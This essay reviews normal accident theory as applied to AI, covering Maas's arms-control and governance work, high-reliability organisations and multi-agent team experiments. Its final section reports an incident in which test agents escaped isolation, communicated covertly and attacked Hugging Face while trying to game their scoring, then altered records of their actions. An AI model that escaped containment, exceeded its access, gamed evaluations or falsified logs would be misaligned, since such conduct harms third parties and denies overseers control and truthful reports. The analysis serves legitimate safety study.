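Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford University argue for a broader system modelled on the adverse-event reporting long used in healthcare and transport. A drug can pass its trials and still harm patients who take it with another medicine, and doctors' reports are one way to discover this. Gailmard and colleagues argue that many risks of advanced AI also depend on context and may appear only after release, which limits what testing beforehand can achieve. Their system would continuously collect structured reports from developers and from the people and companies that use the models.

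Reports from users matter for normal accidents because a developer sees its own model, while a hospital or bank sees how the model interacts with everything around it. These reports don't solve the problem Maas raises of near-accidents that leave no visible sign, since users can't report what they haven't noticed. To work out a failure rate, a regulator also needs to know how often the model was used, because fifty reports could come from a thousand uses or a billion.

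### Arms control

Maas turned to binding rules for competitors in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). The article compares military AI with nuclear weapons and draws three lessons:

1. States can slow or even reverse the spread of a weapon by building norms against it into institutions.
2. Organised groups of experts, which political scientists call epistemic communities, can help to bring arms control about.
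3. Many military uses of AI will remain prone to normal accidents, so assurances of "meaningful human control" are "largely inadequate".

The third lesson goes further on human supervision than the 2018 paper, which told regulators only not to trust "solely" in a human in the loop. If Maas is right, a treaty that allowed autonomous weapons on condition of meaningful human control would leave much of the accident risk in place, and states would have to restrict some of the weapons themselves. This is close to an option the 2018 paper left out, giving up the technology altogether. That may be unrealistic for a whole technology, but states have given up particular weapons before.

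However, nuclear history only partly supports the third lesson. Petrov rejected a false warning in 1983, but he had a few minutes to think and a reason for doubt. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted one. Human control seems to help a lot when people have time and some independent way to judge the machine, and very little when they have neither. A treaty could try to guarantee those conditions, which would be more useful than promising that a person will press the button.

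The comparison with nuclear weapons also has limits, and Maas grants that there are "key differences". An important one is that restrictions on autonomous weapons are harder to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and look for enrichment plants, but an autonomous weapon may look identical to a remotely controlled one, and a software update could turn one into the other.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) asked how large a military accident or attack could become. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions, within minutes to several years. Autonomous weapons alone probably won't cause one soon. One estimate they discuss assumes small drones that cost $100 each and succeed half the time. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones, which would cost $20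 million, or $40 million including delivery. That is cheap, but a 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases of military attack drones at only about 2,000 over the following decade. Maas and his colleagues accept that determined states could build far more.

They consider AI combined with nuclear weapons much more dangerous, even if no state lets a computer decide to launch. AI could speed up a crisis until leaders have too little time to think. It could fail in a supporting system, such as an electricity grid that nuclear forces depend on, or add fakes to the information that reaches leaders. An enemy could use it to hack the command system or find submarines that were previously safe. In most of these cases a person still makes the final decision, but even an alert and sceptical person may have bad information and no time. This supports the third lesson of 2019 more firmly than automation bias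 does.

Normal accident theory plays only a small part in this analysis. Maas and colleagues use the theory to explain past false alarms and to warn against automating launch decisions, and they expect normal accidents to "inevitably play a role" in nuclear risk. But they cite the 2018 paper for the "question" of whether AI will be equally susceptible to such accidents. That wording suits the evidence better than Maas's 2018 advice to regulators, which was to treat these accidents as inevitable.

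### From accidents to institutions

In most of his later work, Maas turns from accidents to the design of laws and institutions for a technology that keeps changing. His doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change* (2020), covers three kinds of change. New uses of AI make existing rules outdated. States may use AI to monitor, enforce or contest international law, which changes how the law works. And global governance has been shifting from comprehensive treaties towards a patchwork of smaller, often informal institutions.

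Accidents fit into this scheme as one type of problem among several. In *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021), a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Maas argues that regulators should look past the technology to the changes it causes in society, and should ask which of six "problem logics" they face. Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, lists the six as follows:

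- ethical challenges
- security threats
- physical safety risks
- structural changes
- common benefits
- disruption in governance

A problem logic is a type of governance problem, which Maas defines by what causes it and which responses suit it. The 2018 paper had only two types, "(ab)use" and "accident", and most of the new ones subdivide "(ab)use". For instance, biased sentencing software is an ethical challenge, automated hacking is a security threat, and AI that finds submarines causes a structural change. A normal accident would usually be a safety risk. The longer list is more useful to a regulator because these problems need different responses. Adding slack to a system wouldn't address submarine detection, nor would a ban on hacking prevent accidents. But "safety risk" covers both component failures and normal accidents, which Perrow argued need different remedies.

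In *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), which grew out of his dissertation, Maas argues that people can choose AI's course, but that doing so depends on global institutions that are effective, coherent and able to withstand the disruption AI causes. According to Rayón-Viña, he expects no single world regulator, so new rules will have to fit in among existing bodies for areas such as trade, aviation and human rights. Critics think this arrangement produces conflicting rules and lets powerful states pick whichever forum suits them. Maas defends it as more flexible, because different institutions can try different responses and the others can keep working if one fails or is taken over.

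This resembles the 2018 proposal to vary AI architectures, but applied to institutions. In Perrow's terms, the patchwork would be complex but loosely coupled, like a university, so it could survive its own mistakes. It would also be slow to act. Many separate bodies may adapt well to a technology over a decade, but they are badly placed to stop a failure that spreads within minutes, because that requires someone with the authority to act at once. Perrow's conflict between local and central control therefore also applies to groups of organisations.

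The 2019 lesson about experts clearly carries over into the book. In his newsletter post *Infrequently asked questions about my new book*, which links to the free PDF, Maas lists the prospects for expert-led arms control among the book's questions. In a footnote, he acknowledges "a whole bunch of unanswered questions and gaps". *Treaty-Following AI* (December 2025) extends the interest in institutions by proposing that states build AI agents to follow instructions except where doing so would breach an agreed treaty.

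Rayón-Viña thinks the book's great strength is that it connects social, legal and institutional change, and finds asking what kind of problem a regulator faces more useful than another list of principles. Rayón-Viña also criticises the book's length, since the main argument doesn't properly start until the fourth chapter. A more serious criticism is that the method needs skilled staff and coordination between departments, which many governments lack, and Maas doesn't explain in detail who would pay for them. Rayón-Viña also finds too little about power, especially about why those who benefit from opacity or rapid technological change would agree to restrain themselves. The same objection applies to the 2018 proposals, under which companies and armies would give up some speed and secrecy and get little in return.

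## Who has built on the argument and who disputes it

Three specialists in language technology, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, cite Maas as one of two authors who had already applied Perrow's framework to AI. The other is Alan Chan, whose 2021 workshop paper on loss of control gives them the point that models can fail on data unlike their training data. They add two properties to complexity and coupling:

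- **Availability.** Few organisations can build a reactor, but many people can run an AI model, so failures can start in far more places.
- **Incompleteness.** People expect a nuclear plant to work under normal conditions, whereas an AI model usually works only up to some level of accuracy.

Availability strengthens Maas's case that some failure is certain, because more users mean more chances to fail. Incompleteness mostly predicts component failures, since a model that is wrong 20% of the time can cause harm without interacting with anything.

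Maas wrote in 2018 that many AI systems were already tightly coupled. Five years later, Bianchi and colleagues judged that AI was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another, though they expected this to change. One of their examples is a self-driving car whose language model controls the brakes and steering. They suggest a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation, which would loosen the coupling without changing the model. This implies that coupling depends on how people deploy AI, which Maas's own proposals to add slack also assume. Maas and Bianchi's group therefore disagree mainly about whether people will accept the delay.

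Gabriel and co-authors (2024) are more practical, and turn the factors Maas lists into points for intervention.

### Reliable organisations

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich answers Perrow directly, without citing Maas. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that catastrophic errors are avoidable if the people and the AI together work as a high-reliability organisation. Such an organisation has five properties:

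1. **Preoccupation with failure.** Its members study every mistake and near miss, and take a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
2. **Reluctance to simplify.** It employs people with different expertise, who can offer competing explanations of an event.
3. **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always knows what the system is doing and checks for unexpected influences.
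4. **Commitment to resilience.** Teams practise improvising.
5. **Under-specified structures.** Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of an anomaly travels widely instead of up a fixed chain.

Dietterich wants AI systems to share these properties, for instance by combining different models and by knowing which problems to pass to which person. The paper's most useful argument is that police shouldn't deploy face recognition in body cameras. In 15 trials of the technology at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were false. Dietterich thinks careful staff could manage that by checking each alarm, but an officer facing someone who may be armed could not.

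Here Dietterich concedes a good deal to Perrow, who also thought society should do without some systems. Dietterich's last recommendation is that AI should watch the human team for overconfidence or complacency and have the power to halt operations. This is harder to defend, because Maas's warning about added safeguards applies to it and this safeguard would have a great deal of authority.

### Teams of AI agents

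Two experiments from late 2026 test whether organisation matters when the workers are AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight programming. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost $108,000 and exceed the total budget of $100,000, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

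The teams made worse choices than the single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But on a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on another task.

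Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix it when they did. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team in the sepsis task, and how much of that improvement those three behaviours explain statistically.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained |
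|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one programmer who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Only combining the lead with the specification worked fairly consistently, and on the news task it closed the gap only partly for one model. The three behaviours also explained much less in that task. All five models were Anthropic's.

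*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of AI agents that each served a different person and competed for something limited, such as a clinic's appointments. When agents working for researchers shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single coordinator acting for everyone achieved 64%. Larger teams also left more of the work undone. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a team lead helped at every size. In the clinic, which had no lead, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

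These results favour Dietterich, since simple changes in organisation removed much of the harm. They also bear on Perrow's dilemma. Perrow thought the centre of an organisation could not know enough about local details, but a single agent can read every user's request or every line of a small program. For small groups, AI may therefore let one decision-maker have both the overview and the details. The advantage has limits, since in the computing task the lead instructed to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users, but not in the largest teams.

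Neither experiment tests normal accident theory as a whole. The agents were poor at dividing responsibility, but no small failure cascaded through a tightly coupled system. Cutting links between agents is also not a general remedy. Without messages, the Opus 5 teams fell to 7% of the best result in the computing task. In the clinic, where they still shared patient notes, they did better without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%).

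*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives some support to Maas's proposal to vary the systems in use. In its experiments, groups of nine agents had to divide jobs between two resources. When all nine saw the same number in their instructions, they tended to respond alike, and with one model no group finished all eight jobs. When the researchers gave agents within each group a mix of the same numbers, nine of the 24 groups did. Small differences in what the agents saw were enough to help, even though the agents were copies of one model.

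### System safety

Nancy Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control, and she rejects the choice between accepting accidents and relying on a good organisation. In her approach, system safety, engineers first decide which states of a system are dangerous, then design controls to keep the system out of them. These controls include managers and regulators as well as software. At Three Mile Island, an engineer didn't have to foresee the whole sequence of failures to know that operators needed a direct reading of the relief valve's position.

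Leveson's reply to Perrow's claim that nobody can list all the possible interactions is strong, because there may be far fewer dangerous states than ways of reaching them. She is answering Perrow rather than Maas, but her reply applies equally to AI. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes this connection, arguing that engineers can't make AI safe by working on the model alone and must also analyse the setting and institutions in which people use it. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after Leveson's book, treats loss of control over AI as an unfolding process more than a single decisive moment.

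*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, cites Leveson's account of SUBSAFE, a safety programme the US Navy set up after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. The Navy has lost only one submarine since, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. A nuclear submarine is complex and tightly coupled, so this record counts against the strongest reading of Perrow. However, SUBSAFE has a deliberately narrow focus on keeping water out and recovering from flooding, a danger that engineers understand well. Developers of AI agents can also name some dangerous states, such as unauthorised access to the internet, but they may have much more trouble finding every route to them.

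### Testing the theory

A theory that accidents are inevitable is hard to refute, because any accident seems to confirm it and a quiet period may only mean that the accident hasn't happened yet. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, draw on earlier work by Shrivastava and others, who objected that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the wait for an accident is longer than the system's life. For example, a plant with a one in 100,000 chance of disaster each year has only a 0.04% chance over 40 years. This is less reassuring for AI, because people may use a model billions of times even if its developer retires it after a year.

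According to Williams and Yampolskiy, Shrivastava and the others also reconciled normal accident theory with high-reliability theory by applying them to different stages in an organisation's life. An organisation begins with good procedures, and high-reliability theory explains its safety record. Its staff then gradually take more shortcuts, because these are efficient and nothing goes wrong. If an emergency suddenly requires close coordination, they are unprepared, and a normal accident follows. The account is plausible, but it also makes high-reliability theory harder to refute, since its supporters can always say that an organisation that had an accident was no longer highly reliable.

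The gradual departure from procedure resembles the normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organisation comes to accept an unsafe practice because it hasn't yet led to disaster. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply it to AI companies. They don't cite Maas, and they present their account as a complement to Perrow's. They name four causes:

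- pressure to produce
- false assurance from past success
- divisions within an organisation that stop safety information from reaching the people who need it
- oversight that loses its independence

They admit that the full evidence for their theory exists only after a disaster, but propose a partial test. If companies are learning, their safety policies should change after new safety information appears, and if they are drifting, the policies should change after competitors make moves.

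Normal accident theory needs a similar test. Researchers could rate AI systems for complexity and coupling before anything goes wrong, and later compare their accidents. If the systems rated more complex and tightly coupled had no more accidents from unforeseen interactions than the others, after adjusting for usage, that would be evidence against the theory. Existing records are not much help. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in only eight, but an unintentional failure isn't necessarily a normal accident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public reports usually lack the information needed to explain an agent's failure, such as its reasoning or browsing history.

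### The Hugging Face incident

Investigators had much of that information for the best-documented AI accident so far. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

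Many of the agents had impossible tasks and kept looking for a way to pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most already had answers that would have passed, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and broke into part of OpenAI's own research network.

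Several features of the incident fit Perrow's theory. OpenAI lists several causes: training that had rewarded cheating, tasks with no safe way to give up, unknown flaws in software, and the absence of safeguards that it used in its products. The agents communicated through an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. That service was also connected to the internet, so one component served many agents and two purposes, which is what Perrow meant by a common-mode connection. The incident also complicates the view that coupling depends on deployment, because the agents connected themselves even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart.

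The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) therefore has some basis for calling the incident a normal accident, but the label fits badly in other ways. In Perrow's examples, small failures coincide by chance, whereas these agents were looking for flaws they could combine, which makes a combination more likely. Suppose an escape requires three flaws, and a random action has a one in a thousand chance of hitting each. Random attempts would hit all three together about once in a billion tries. An agent that recognises each flaw as it finds it can work through them in turn, in about 3,000 attempts on average, and agents that share their discoveries can divide the work. The incident also falls between Maas's two categories, since nobody misused the agents, yet they attacked a company on purpose.

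The coupling between the agents' actions and OpenAI's response wasn't especially tight either. In late May, six weeks before the attack, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, staff repaired and rebuilt the service after an outage, and resumed testing without understanding what the messages meant. OpenAI says its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running on these tests. It also found that the instructions and controls of its public products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. On this evidence the incident was largely avoidable, and Perrow would probably have put most of the blame on management.

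The early signs partly fit the account of Barkett and colleagues. Safety information within OpenAI didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. But there is less sign that those people had come to see the behaviour as acceptable, because they don't seem to have known its significance.

Calling the incident a normal accident could also make it easier to excuse, because the term implies that it was inevitable. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects that talk of agents "going rogue" hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed the breach. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself.

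Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also hold the company responsible, though they use "normal" in a different sense from Perrow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI is a tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and favour standards for how companies organise safety. They don't think the problem is solved, since controls will have to improve as agents do.

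Maas feared that AI might give few warnings before a serious accident. The OpenAI incident was a warning by most accounts, including the company's own, and Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that its immediate consequences were limited. Unlike the opaque networks Maas had in mind, the agents also left written reasoning that investigators could read. Kapoor and Narayanan are encouraged by how bad the agents were at hiding their traces.

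That may not last. The agents researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. One of the investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this might be the last major warning. Maas worried most about near-accidents that leave no visible sign. In this case there were signs from late May, but the people who saw them didn't recognise what they meant.
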